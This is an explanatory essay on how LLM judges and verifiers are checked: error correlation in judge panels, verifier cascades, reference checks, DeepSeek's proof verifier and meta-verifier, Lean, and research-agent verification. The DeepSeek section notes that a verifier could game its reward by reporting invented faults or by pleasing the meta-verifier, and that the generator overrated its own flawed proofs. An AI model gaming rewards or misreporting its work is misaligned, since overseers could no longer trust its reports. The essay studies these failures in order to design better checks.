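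LLM judges are often competent in this sense, but their independence is doubtful. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions with four options. Two models that chose wrong options at random would agree a third of the time, while two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time when both were wrong. Models from the same developer agreed on errors more often. More accurate models did too, so replacing weak judges with strong ones may make a panel less independent.

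### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far a panel of nine models falls short of nine independent judges. The models came from seven families and included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Each judged 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses between two explanations of a situation. Each item had labels from a hundred people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

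The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose average verdict would be as noisy as the panel's. Score each verdict 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let φ be the average correlation between two judges' scores. If one score has variance v, the average of k scores has variance (v/k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ). The average of n independent scores has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives

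n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On MNLI, the correlation between the judges' errors (φ) was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Each judge was wrong on about 32% of items. Two independent judges with that error rate would both be wrong on about 11% of items, and this correlation raises the figure to 19%.

Extra judges therefore add little. Five judges were worth 1.96 effective votes on average, and adding four more, which takes 80% more calls, added only 0.22. If the average correlation stays at 0.391, a panel of any size is limited to 1/0.391, or about 2.6 effective votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes with 32 judges on the same three datasets.

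To see how much this lowers accuracy, Kohli simulated nine judges that made the same kinds of error at the same rates, but independently. The simulation also let error rates vary with an item's difficulty. The table shows accuracy in per cent. Its last row is RewardBench, a preference task in which a judge picks the better of two responses.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Equal votes | Better of two weighting methods | Best single judge | Simulated independent judges |
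|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7 | 89.5 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

On MNLI, the real panel scored 22 points lower than the simulated one and did no better than its best member. On the other three datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Even unanimous agreement was weak evidence that a label was correct. All nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI items, and their label was wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

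Better aggregation did not help much. One of the two weighting methods infers each judge's error rates from patterns of agreement, much as Weaver does, and the other weights judges by their accuracy on labelled items. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one on any dataset. A third method, which also accounts for the correlations, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but scored 2.5 points lower than equal voting on AlphaNLI.

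The table only partly supports Kohli's conclusion that the bottleneck is the judges and not the algorithm. Giving all the weight to the best judge is also a way of weighting votes, and on SNLI it would have gained 6.5 of the missing 14 points, far more than either method did. Weights proportional to accuracy cannot achieve this, because a judge with 84% accuracy gets barely more weight than one with 75%. A developer with enough labelled items to weight a panel can instead use them to find its best judge, and then pay for one call instead of nine.

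### Whether ambiguous labels explain the result

Many of these items have no clear right answer. Kohli took a third of each sample from the items on which people disagreed most. When people are almost evenly divided, nine judges who share the less common reading count as nine shared errors. Kohli also simulated panels of ten people by drawing from the human labels, and these too were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 votes.

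The preference task, RewardBench, provides the best evidence against the objection that ambiguous labels explain the shared errors. Its labels are fixed, and the panel matched them 92.7% of the time, so few of them can be ambiguous. Yet the effective number of votes was 1.99, the lowest in the table. RewardBench is also the closest of the four tasks to choosing among candidate answers. Correlation lowered accuracy by 6.8 points there, less than on the other tasks, because the judges made fewer errors. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number of votes was 2.67, slightly more than on the full set but far below nine.

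Li and colleagues compared the spread of the judges' votes with the spread of the human labels, which avoided the need for one correct label. By this comparison, 32 judges were equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.8 people. Ambiguity therefore explains some of the shortfall, but most of it remains.

Changing the prompt did not make the judges more independent. Rewording the question, reversing the order of the labels and sampling more randomly all left the effective number near 2.2, and asking the judges to reason first lowered it to 1.94. But Kohli gave every judge the same prompt in each run, so this result does not contradict the gains Guan and Du found from varying prompts within a panel.

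Mixing models from different companies did not help much either. Pairs from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

### When a correlated panel still helps

A panel with a low effective number of votes can still beat its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026), which presents a way to label e-commerce data, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. Together they were worth about 2.6 effective votes, hardly more than Kohli's nine judges, but the panel beat every individual judge. Two or three effective votes can improve on one if the judges are about equally good, but if one judge is much better than the rest, equal voting mostly dilutes that judge's verdicts.

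Other recent panels have done no better than Kohli's. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took the median score of three or four judges on seven sets of graded responses. The median was not clearly better than the best single judge on any of the seven sets.

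Choosing judges for their differences can recover a little accuracy. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and replaced at most two. The best replacements raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points across four datasets. A version of the search that favoured diversity removed judges from among the six most accurate and added judges ranked 15th or lower. The strongest judges' verdicts had been redundant. A developer needs labelled items to find such swaps.

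### Why later checks in a chain catch fewer errors

A chain of verifiers accepts an answer only if it passes every check. For example, the system that Moshkov and colleagues entered in the mathematical olympiad required full marks from all 16 judgments of a proof.

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, worked out how reliable a chain of independent checks is. Each check multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is correct by the ratio of the true-acceptance rate to the false-acceptance rate. If half of all answers are correct, every correct answer passes, and 30% of wrong answers pass each check, the odds start at 1:1 and rise to 3.3:1 after one check and about 411:1 after five, a reliability of 99.8%.

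*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* drops the assumption that every wrong answer is equally likely to pass. For example, among 100 wrong answers, 50 might be obvious and pass a check 10% of the time, while the other 50 are deceptive and pass 50% of the time. The first check passes 5 obvious errors and 25 deceptive ones, or 30% of the total. Most of the remaining errors are deceptive, so the second check passes 13 of the 30, or 43%. The third passes about 6 of the 13, or 48%. If each check independently passed 30% of errors, fewer than 3 would remain after the third. The pass rate rises, even though the verifier is unchanged, because the errors that survive early checks are the ones most likely to pass again.

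Let p be the share of answers that are correct to begin with, and let α be the chance that a particular wrong answer passes one check. Let m_k be the average of α^k over all wrong answers, which is the share of them that pass k checks. If correct answers always pass, the reliability of the accepted answers is

r_k = p / (p + (1 − p) × m_k)

This formula is the precision ceiling a/s applied to the whole chain as if it were a single verifier that accepts every correct answer and a fraction m_k of the wrong ones. If α is the same for every wrong answer, m_k equals α^k and the formula reduces to Aksu's result.

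The table gives reliability when half of all answers are correct, 30% of wrong answers pass a single check, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3.

| Checks | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

The two columns start at the same value, so a developer who tests only one check cannot tell which column applies. After five checks, 4.7% of accepted answers are wrong instead of 0.24%, about 20 times as many.

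In this example, reliability still approaches 100%, but slowly. If the verifier never catches some errors, reliability levels off below 100%. Suppose 20% of wrong answers pass every time. Then m_k cannot fall below 0.2, however many checks of the same kind are added. If half of all answers are correct at the start, reliability cannot exceed 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83%. On a harder question, where only one answer in ten is correct, the limit is 36%.

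### When another check does harm

Real verifiers also reject correct answers, and they reject some correct answers more often than others. Another check raises reliability only if, among the answers that have passed so far, correct ones are more likely than wrong ones to pass it. In one example from the paper, wrong answers behave as in the table above, while correct answers pass a single check 67% of the time on average.

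| Checks | Correct answers that pass all | Wrong answers that pass all | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 30% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 33% | 9.5% | 77.6% |
| 5 | 18% | 4.9% | 78.7% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 1.8% | 75.1% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 62.3% |

The first check passes correct answers more than twice as often as wrong ones. By the sixth, the wrong answers that remain are so deceptive that 78% of them pass, compared with 76% of the remaining correct ones. From then on, each check lowers reliability. Under independence, the same average rates would predict a reliability above 99.9% after ten checks. (Repeated checks decided by majority can also lower precision, though under a different condition.)

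A system that keeps drawing candidates until one passes is right with probability a/s, the reliability in the last column. With five checks, it would draw about nine candidates for each one it accepted and be right 79% of the time. With 20, it would draw about 120 and be right only 62% of the time. Going from five checks to 20 would therefore lower accuracy as well as use more compute, whereas the paper suggests that a system able to draw replacement candidates loses only compute when it rejects correct answers.

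These figures all come from a mathematical model that the paper tests only on synthetic data. The test generates verdicts on 4,000 simulated answers from assumed distributions, then recovers those distributions from the verdicts. With eight verdicts per wrong answer, the fitted model predicted a reliability of 95.4% after five checks, close to the true value of 95.3%. The estimation therefore works if verifiers behave as the model assumes, but the test is not evidence that language models behave that way or that a correlation of 0.3 is typical.

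Evidence from real models supports at least the central assumption. On Zhao and colleagues' AIME problem, one wrong answer passed 76% of its checks, while others passed 22% or fewer. At those rates, the first would pass all five checks in a chain about a quarter of the time, and the others almost never would.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured how many wrong answers pass a single check. On grade-school problems, GPT-4o-mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a version with 14 billion. These rates are upper limits on the share of wrong answers that GPT-4o-mini would always accept. The true share may be much smaller, because some answers that passed once might fail if checked again.

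A stronger verifier accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more correct ones. On hard MATH problems, GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5% of a 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers, compared with 42% for GPT-4o-mini. But it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it rejected roughly 15% of the correct ones. If five such checks in a chain each rejected correct answers independently at that rate, together they would discard more than half of all correct answers.

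A developer can estimate the correlation by checking each of the generator's wrong answers just twice, but the limit on reliability is much harder to estimate. The synthetic experiments included a case where 10% of wrong answers always pass and one where the same 10% pass 97% of the time. Reliability is limited to 91% in the first case and has no limit below 100% in the second, yet the two could hardly be distinguished with five verdicts per answer. Fifty verdicts per answer were enough to tell them apart.

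### Close votes and evidence from tests

If verifiers of the same kind share their errors, the natural remedy is to add a check that uses different evidence. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, tested this on 3,241 programs written by seven models. Seven LLM judges voted on whether each program was correct, without running it. Shu then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running about 20% of the program's tests.

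By Kohli's measure, the replacement changed the panel from 2.61 effective votes to 2.57, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. But the panel's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3% when the replaced judge was chosen at random. One vote can change a majority of seven only when the judges split 4 to 3, which happened on 16.2% of the programs. Accuracy rose by 11.2 points on those programs and did not change on the rest. The average correlation does not reflect this gain because it weights all programs equally, including the large majority where one vote cannot change the result.

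Which judge the system replaces also matters. If the system always replaces a judge on the majority side, the test result decides every 4-to-3 split. Accuracy on those programs then rises from 62.1% to 81.7%, and overall accuracy reaches 85.6%. The system can also skip the tests on all other programs, which would save compute if the tests required a lot of it.

In this experiment, a test run took 0.05 seconds and a judge call took 5.7 seconds. The tests alone were right 87.6% of the time and the best single judge 87.2%, both more often than any version of the panel. Of the panel's 569 errors, 370 were on programs where the vote was not close, so replacing one member could not have corrected them. Shu's result is a good reason not to judge a new check by effective votes alone, but it does not justify keeping the panel.

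The experiment also favours the tests, because they are a subset of the ones that define a correct program, so they can miss a bug but never reject a correct program. A check that makes both kinds of error might help less. Shu also simulated signals that were as accurate overall as the tests but made errors at random, and these gained more on the split votes, 14.6 points on average. The benefit therefore came from the tests' accuracy on close cases, and the experiment does not show that their errors were independent of the judges'.

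### Sending agreement to a check against references

A system that requests more evidence only when its judges disagree will miss the errors they all share. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) addresses these errors with a method that can treat agreement as unreliable. Three small open models judged short factual claims from memory. Half of the claims were true, and Zhou and Lin made the rest by changing a number or a name in true claims.

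The method first tests the panel of three judges on labelled false claims. It measures the correlation between their mistakes and compares how often all three accept a false claim with how often independent judges would. Among altered numbers that GPT-4o could detect, all three accepted 15.9%, about three times the rate expected from independent judges. For altered names, the figure was 3.1%, about 18 times the expected rate. The method classes the panel as risky if the correlation exceeds 0.15, the ratio of the observed rate to the expected rate exceeds 1.5, and chance is an unlikely explanation. From then on, whenever a majority accepts a claim, the same judges check it again using a trusted reference text.

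The table shows results for the altered numbers, averaged over ten random splits of the data. Reference checks are the judge calls, out of a possible 900, that include a reference.

| Method | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Reference checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no references | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| References when judges disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 |
| References when a majority accepts (JuryProbe) | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |
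| References for every claim | 0% | 100% | 900 |

JuryProbe, which checks the claims that the majority accepted, removed all the false acceptances, while checking disagreements left nearly half of them for about the same number of calls. However, JuryProbe does not recheck rejected claims, so it lost 42% of the true claims. Checking every claim removed all the false acceptances and lost no true claims, but it took about twice as many calls. Zhou and Lin put the cost of the calls at around a thousandth of a cent per claim, so making fewer calls matters only when trusted references are expensive to obtain.

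The statistical test only decides whether to turn the reference checks on. If it classes a panel as risky, the method is the same as checking every accepted claim. The test therefore helps only when it leaves the checks off, which it did reliably on just one set, made up of claims that contradict themselves. On that set, it avoided fetching references for 28% of claims, but the share of false claims accepted was 1.3% instead of 0.9%. Zhou and Lin found no natural set of claims on which the test reliably left the checks off.

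A panel that has been cleared on one kind of error can also fail on another. One panel was cleared on self-contradictory claims, but when it was then given altered numbers, it accepted 42.9% of the false claims. The panel's own verdicts would not have exposed this problem, because finding shared errors takes new labelled examples. In an experiment by Rajput and colleagues, a verifier's estimate of a system's error rate stayed near 3% while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%.

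The perfect scores depend on references that directly contradict the altered claims. Zhou and Lin also tested scientific claims, using a simple keyword search to find the references. These references still cut the share of false claims accepted from 21.1% to about 2%, but they also cut the share of true claims accepted from 59.5% to about 30%, because the search often failed to find the evidence. Larger judges without references did not solve the problem. Three models with 27 to 72 billion parameters unanimously accepted 21 of the same 190 false scientific claims, compared with 10 for the three small models.

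## Checking mathematical proofs against a grading rubric

JuryProbe's judges caught false claims by comparing them with a trusted reference text. A proof of a new theorem has no such text, so a verifier has to find any errors from the proof alone. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to do this. The model writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, grades them under a fixed rubric and revises them.

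Comparing final answers is enough to check a calculation such as Tim's cable bill, but not a proof. Many proof problems have no final answer. When there is one, a solver can reach it without proving it, by testing a few small cases and assuming that the pattern continues.

Even strong general-purpose models miss serious errors in proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 attempts at two hard olympiad problems. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Neither giving it a reference solution nor taking the majority of five verdicts fixed this.

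### Three grades and a written analysis

Under DeepSeek's rubric, a proof gets 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details, and 0 if it has a fatal error or a severe gap. A proof that cites a published result without proving it cannot get 1. Before giving the grade, the verifier writes an analysis that goes through the key steps and explains how any error affects the proof.

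The same rubric applies to every problem, so the verifier can use it even when nobody knows a solution. Olympiad graders, by contrast, usually work from a marking scheme written for one problem. An example scheme in *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) awards 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it is periodic.

Such a scheme can record partial progress in more detail, but even experts apply it unevenly. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to six olympiad problems and had two experts grade the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other. A marking scheme may not help a model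 much. When Mahdavi and colleagues added one to a Qwen3 judge's prompt, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose only from 23% to 24%.

To train DeepSeek's verifier, experts first graded a sample of model-written proofs under the three-level rubric. The verifier then practised on these proofs and earned a reward of

1 − |its grade − the expert's grade|

for each one, provided that its analysis followed the required format. A verifier that gave 1 to a proof the expert had graded 0.5 would earn half the reward.

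### Checking the faults a verifier reports

This reward depends only on the grade, not the reasons for it. Suppose a proof by induction never establishes its base case, and the expert gives it 0. A verifier that misses the gap but wrongly rejects a valid inequality, and so also gives 0, earns the full reward. Training can therefore produce a verifier that grades well but reports faults that don't exist. Its grades would still be useful for choosing among proofs, but a generator would waste effort trying to fix those faults.

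Shao and colleagues addressed this with a second model, the meta-verifier, which reads the problem, the proof and the verifier's analysis. It rates the analysis 0 if all the reported faults are false, 0.5 if only some are, and 1 if they are all real and the analysis has no other defects, such as a grade that doesn't match the faults. They trained the meta-verifier on analyses that experts had rated. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an analysis that reported only false faults received no reward.

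On proofs held out from training, the meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's grades remained as accurate as before. The analyses may have improved less than this suggests, because the meta-verifier also supplied the reward, and the verifier could have learned to write analyses that this particular model rates highly.

The meta-verifier also doesn't check for errors the verifier missed. Its instructions are to treat an analysis that reports no faults as reasonable, even if the proof has obvious errors. Only the reward for accurate grades discourages the verifier from missing errors. This may be why the second check improved the analyses but not the grades.

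Confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, and Shao and colleagues used this to replace human graders in the last two rounds of training. The verifier analysed each new proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a fault. The proof received the lowest grade given by any analysis if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses with that grade. If the meta-verifier confirmed none of the reported faults, the proof received a grade of 1. The remaining proofs went to experts or were left out.

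DeepSeek also trained the generator to grade its own work, because it had tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The proof's grade made up 76% of the new reward, and the quality of the self-assessment made up 24%. A generator that correctly grades its own proof as worthless can therefore earn 0.24, while one that grades the same proof as perfect earns 0. The final model both writes and checks proofs.

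### From 64 proofs to one

For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues used a search that alternates between checking and revising proofs. The model writes 64 proofs and analyses each one 64 times, for 4,096 analyses in total. It ranks the proofs by average grade and selects the top 64 from the pool, which in the first round means all of them.

The system then pairs each selected proof with eight of its analyses, giving priority to those that report faults. The model writes a revised proof for each of the 512 pairs, and these proofs join the pool. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 of its analyses, or after 16 rounds. If every revised proof also receives 64 analyses, one round requires 32,768 analyses, and 16 rounds require more than half a million for a single problem.

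Mahdavi and colleagues found that choosing among proofs stopped improving after about 32 judgments per proof, so half of these analyses may add little to the ranking. The extra analyses can still matter for the stopping rule, because a wrong proof with a 95% chance of passing each check would pass all 32 checks 19% of the time and all 64 checks 4% of the time.

Moshkov and colleagues, whose olympiad system follows the same design, measured the downside of a unanimous rule. They compared several rules on 300 proofs, counting a proof as correct if a separate jury of three models gave it full marks.

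| Full marks required | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 judgments | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

Requiring unanimity rejects four out of five correct proofs, which is acceptable because the search keeps them. A rejected proof retains its high average grade, so the model can revise it or submit it if nothing better appears. Accepting a wrong proof is worse because it ends the search for that problem. Unanimity does not always prevent this. Three versions of the model judged one accepted proof eight times each and gave it full marks every time. The proof relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and an explicit counterexample refutes its conclusion.

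### Checking, revision or more samples

Experts graded the proofs that DeepSeek's search produced for three competitions. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 of 42 points. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six problems and got partial credit on a fifth, earning 73.8% of the points. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, it scored 118 of 120, while the best human score was 90.

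Shao and colleagues give no scores for these competitions without the search, so the search's contribution is unknown. They did test simpler revision on 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 olympiad, letting the model revise each proof up to seven times based on its own analysis. The proofs' average grade rose substantially with more revisions, but DeepSeek's own verifier assigned the grades.

Moshkov and colleagues give better evidence about where the gain comes from. The table shows how one version of their model scored on 30 olympiad problems, which the jury graded out of 210 points in total.

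| Method | Points |
|---|---|
| 128 proofs per problem, no revision | 135 |
| 256 proofs, no revision | 139 |
| 128 proofs plus 64 from another version of the model | 159 |
| 128 proofs, then up to seven rounds of revision | 180 |

Doubling the number of proofs added 4 points, while revision added 45. The comparison does not hold compute equal, because seven rounds of revision can produce 896 more proofs. But if every doubling added 4 points, eight times as many proofs would add only 12. The run with revision also used different prompts and up to 64 judgments per proof instead of eight, so revision may not account for all of the remaining difference.

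More checking without revision seems to add less. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a model chose among eight programs for each competitive programming problem. Raising the number of verdicts per program from one to eight increased accuracy from about 43% to 48%. A perfect selector would have reached about 54%, so better checking alone could have added at most about six more points.

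Checking may contribute more by directing the revision. Moshkov and colleagues tried judging each first-round proof only three times, instead of up to 64, and revising the best 32. In 44% of the problems that the full system had solved through revision, this shortcut would have discarded the first-round proof that eventually led to the accepted one. The system might still have solved some of those problems by revising a different proof.

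However, a system can revise proofs successfully without grading each one. Qu and colleagues tested both approaches with QED-Nano, a model with 4 billion parameters, on a benchmark of 60 olympiad-style problems. A search modelled on DeepSeek's raised its score from 40.0% to 54.0% and used 17 times as many tokens as a single attempt. In another method, the model wrote each new proof after reading several earlier ones chosen at random, and judged proofs only in a final knockout tournament. This method scored 56.9% and used 22 times as many tokens as a single attempt. The two scores are too close to rank the methods, but they suggest that much of the gain comes from rewriting earlier attempts, whether or not a verifier has graded them.

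A rubric for rigour can also lower scores when only the final answer is graded. On olympiad problems with numerical answers, the DeepSeek-style search lowered QED-Nano's score from 66.3% to 58.3%. Correct answers often came from solutions that skipped details, and the search replaced those solutions with ones that looked more rigorous but were sometimes wrong. The same search raised the score of GPT-OSS-20B, a larger open model, from 61.5% to 69.8%.

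### What a formal checker settles

A formal proof checker such as Lean replaces 64 opinions with one check. A person or a model writes the theorem and its proof in a precise language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, so a persuasive style has no effect on the result. But writing the proof in this language takes extra work. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), AI agents found a proof about fluid flow in about 88 hours, and translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17.

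A formal checker's error messages can also guide revision. *OProver* (2026) presents a system that writes formal proofs and uses these messages to correct them. Without the correction rounds, its success rate fell by 3.3 to 9.5 percentage points across two model sizes and five benchmarks. Removing those rounds removes the later attempts as well as the messages, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the messages.

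*AlgoVeri* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, using programs that need machine-checked proofs of correctness. Given the same total number of attempts, open models did no better when they repaired failed attempts for up to 15 rounds than when they started afresh each time, and they often did worse. But a Gemini model kept improving with more rounds of repair, so exact feedback helps only if the generator can act on it.

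A formal proof can be valid even if the formal statement doesn't mean what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove the famous conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines "prime" as "odd". The checker will accept a one-line proof because every even number is 1 plus an odd number, but that proof doesn't establish anything about primes.

A subtler version of this problem arose in autumn 2026, when OpenAI submitted a Lean proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined. A committee of five experts reviewed the submission. By early November, Douglas and colleagues were comparing the submission's definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

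Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in their 25 November statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak". It did not establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. Lean could confirm that the proof was valid, but it took people who knew the physics to notice that the original theorem fell short of the announced result.

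## Rubric-guided checking of research agents

A research agent is a language model that searches websites, reads files and runs code over many steps to answer a question. No program can check its answer the way Lean checks a proof, but the web often has evidence about it. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026) present DeepVerifier, which uses a list of common errors to pick out an answer's weakest claims, then looks for outside evidence about them.

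A verifier that has to judge the whole answer tends to redo the research and can repeat the agent's mistakes. Narrower questions are easier to answer. For example, finding a scientist's first paper may take dozens of searches, but checking whether a particular database lists a paper earlier than the one the agent found may take only one.

### From 555 errors to a rubric

To find out what goes wrong, Wan and colleagues ran an open-source agent, Cognitive Kernel-Pro, on 90 tasks that require combining information from several websites. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic. Its trajectories, full records of its steps and their outputs, averaged 33 steps and 8.2 million tokens. About half, roughly 46, ended in a wrong answer.

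Two annotators compared each failed attempt with a human's solution to the same task and listed the concrete mistakes, such as missing a key piece of evidence or misreading an instruction. On average, 63% of the errors one annotator listed matched the other's. The merged list contained 555 errors, or about 12 per failed attempt. Two annotators then grouped 50 of the errors into draft categories, which they merged, dropped and redefined over several rounds. People therefore listed and sorted the errors, although Wan and colleagues describe the taxonomy as automatically constructed.

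The taxonomy has five classes and thirteen subclasses.

| Class | Typical errors |
|---|---|
| Finding sources | Consulting the wrong evidence, relying on generic searches |
| Reasoning | Concluding too early, misinterpreting evidence, making unsupported claims |
| Understanding the problem | Misreading instructions, drifting away from the goal |
| Actions | Using the wrong tool or format |
| Step limit | Running out of steps, often after an early mistake |

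Errors in finding sources were the most common, followed by errors in reasoning. The rubric describes four levels of performance for each class of error. For sources, the top level requires every key claim to rest on a relevant, high-quality source, and the bottom level is for agents that often use vague or unsuitable ones.

The annotators looked for errors only in failed attempts, so their list doesn't show how often the same behaviour occurs in successful ones. If an agent relies on secondary sources just as often when it is right, a verifier that treats such reliance as a warning sign will reject some correct answers. The errors also come from one agent running on one model, and newer agents may fail in other ways.

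### One answer through DeepVerifier

Suppose a research agent has to find out when a chemist published her first paper. It reads her university profile, which lists papers going back to 2004, and answers 2004.

DeepVerifier first summarises the trajectory, because its millions of tokens won't fit in a model's context window. For each step, the summary lists the sources the agent visited and the information it found there, without interpretation. In this example, it lists the profile page and the 2004 paper.

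The system then compares the summary with the taxonomy and matches each suspicious behaviour to one likely error. For example, taking the date from a profile page might count as relying on a secondary source. Next, it writes the fewest questions needed to test the answer, up to three. Each is a yes-or-no question about a named source, such as "Does the publisher's database list a paper by this chemist from before 2004?"

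A second agent, which can search the web, take screenshots and run code, answers the questions. In this example it finds a paper from 1999. A judge reads the task, the summary and these findings, then gives the answer a single score from 1 (entirely incorrect) to 4 (entirely correct). It does not score each criterion separately and average the results. DeepVerifier rejects answers that score 1 or 2.

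After a rejection, the system writes a short reflection and up to three instructions for another attempt, which might include searching the publisher's database by author name. The agent tries again, and the process repeats until DeepVerifier accepts an answer or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. The system can also suggest the answer, 1999, if the evidence already establishes it. Some of the improvement over several rounds may therefore come from answers the verifier found, and Wan and colleagues do not count these cases separately.

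### What evidence and narrower questions add

Wan and colleagues tested the verifier on answers to 90 web-based questions from GAIA, a benchmark of practical research tasks for AI assistants. The published rates imply that 42 answers were wrong and 48 were correct. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejected, and precision is the share of rejected answers that were wrong. F1 combines the two.

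| Version | Wrong answers rejected (of 42) | Correct answers rejected (of 48) | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 30 | 10 | 71% | 75% | 73 |
| Without decomposition | 20 | 3 | 48% | 87% | 62 |
| Without evidence-gathering | 6 | 0 | 14% | 100% | 25 |

Gathering evidence makes the largest difference. Without it, the judge caught obvious failures, such as actions that did not run, but accepted 36 of the 42 wrong answers. A false claim can look plausible in a summary of the agent's work, and the judge can detect it only by checking an outside source.

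The benefit of decomposition, which breaks the check into narrower questions, is less clear. It raised F1 by 12 points, but F1 does not count the correct answers a system accepts. The full system rejected ten more wrong answers than the version without decomposition, but also seven more correct ones, so it gave only three more correct verdicts out of 90. It is still the better filter if wrong answers are harmful, because 76% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 67% without decomposition and 53% of all answers before filtering.

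The experiment also can't show whether the 555 errors were worth collecting, because the version without decomposition removes the summary, the taxonomy and the follow-up questions together. A fairer test of the taxonomy would keep the questions but have the model choose them without a list of common errors.

### Ten rounds of feedback

Wan and colleagues then let the agent revise its answers for up to ten rounds. XBench-DeepSearch is a Chinese benchmark of search tasks, and BrowseComp asks for facts that are extremely hard to find. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

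| Model and benchmark | No feedback | Best round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GAIA | 52 | 60 | 59 |
| GPT-4.1, GAIA | 29.5 | 32.5 | 31.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, XBench-DeepSearch | 41 | 47 | 44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, BrowseComp | 5 | 10 | 9 |

Claude's accuracy on GAIA's 165 questions peaked in round four, with 13 more correct answers than at the start. Eleven of these were on the 90 web-based questions and only two on the other 75, which mostly involve files and reasoning. This fits DeepVerifier's design, since it searches mainly the web for evidence.

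Accuracy peaks because the verifier also rejects correct answers, and a new attempt can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In the test above, it rejected 30 wrong answers and 10 correct ones. If new attempts fixed one in five of the wrong answers and spoiled one in five of the correct ones, the agent would gain six correct answers and lose two. The questions left for later rounds are harder. If new attempts at the same 40 rejected answers fixed only one in twenty of the wrong ones, the agent would gain 1.5 correct answers on average and still lose two. Wan and colleagues likewise found that corrections outnumbered regressions at first but declined quickly, while regressions continued.

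Wrong answers that the verifier accepts also limit the gains, because the agent never retries them. In the same test, 12 of the 90 answers were wrong but accepted, so accuracy could not exceed 87% even if every new attempt succeeded.

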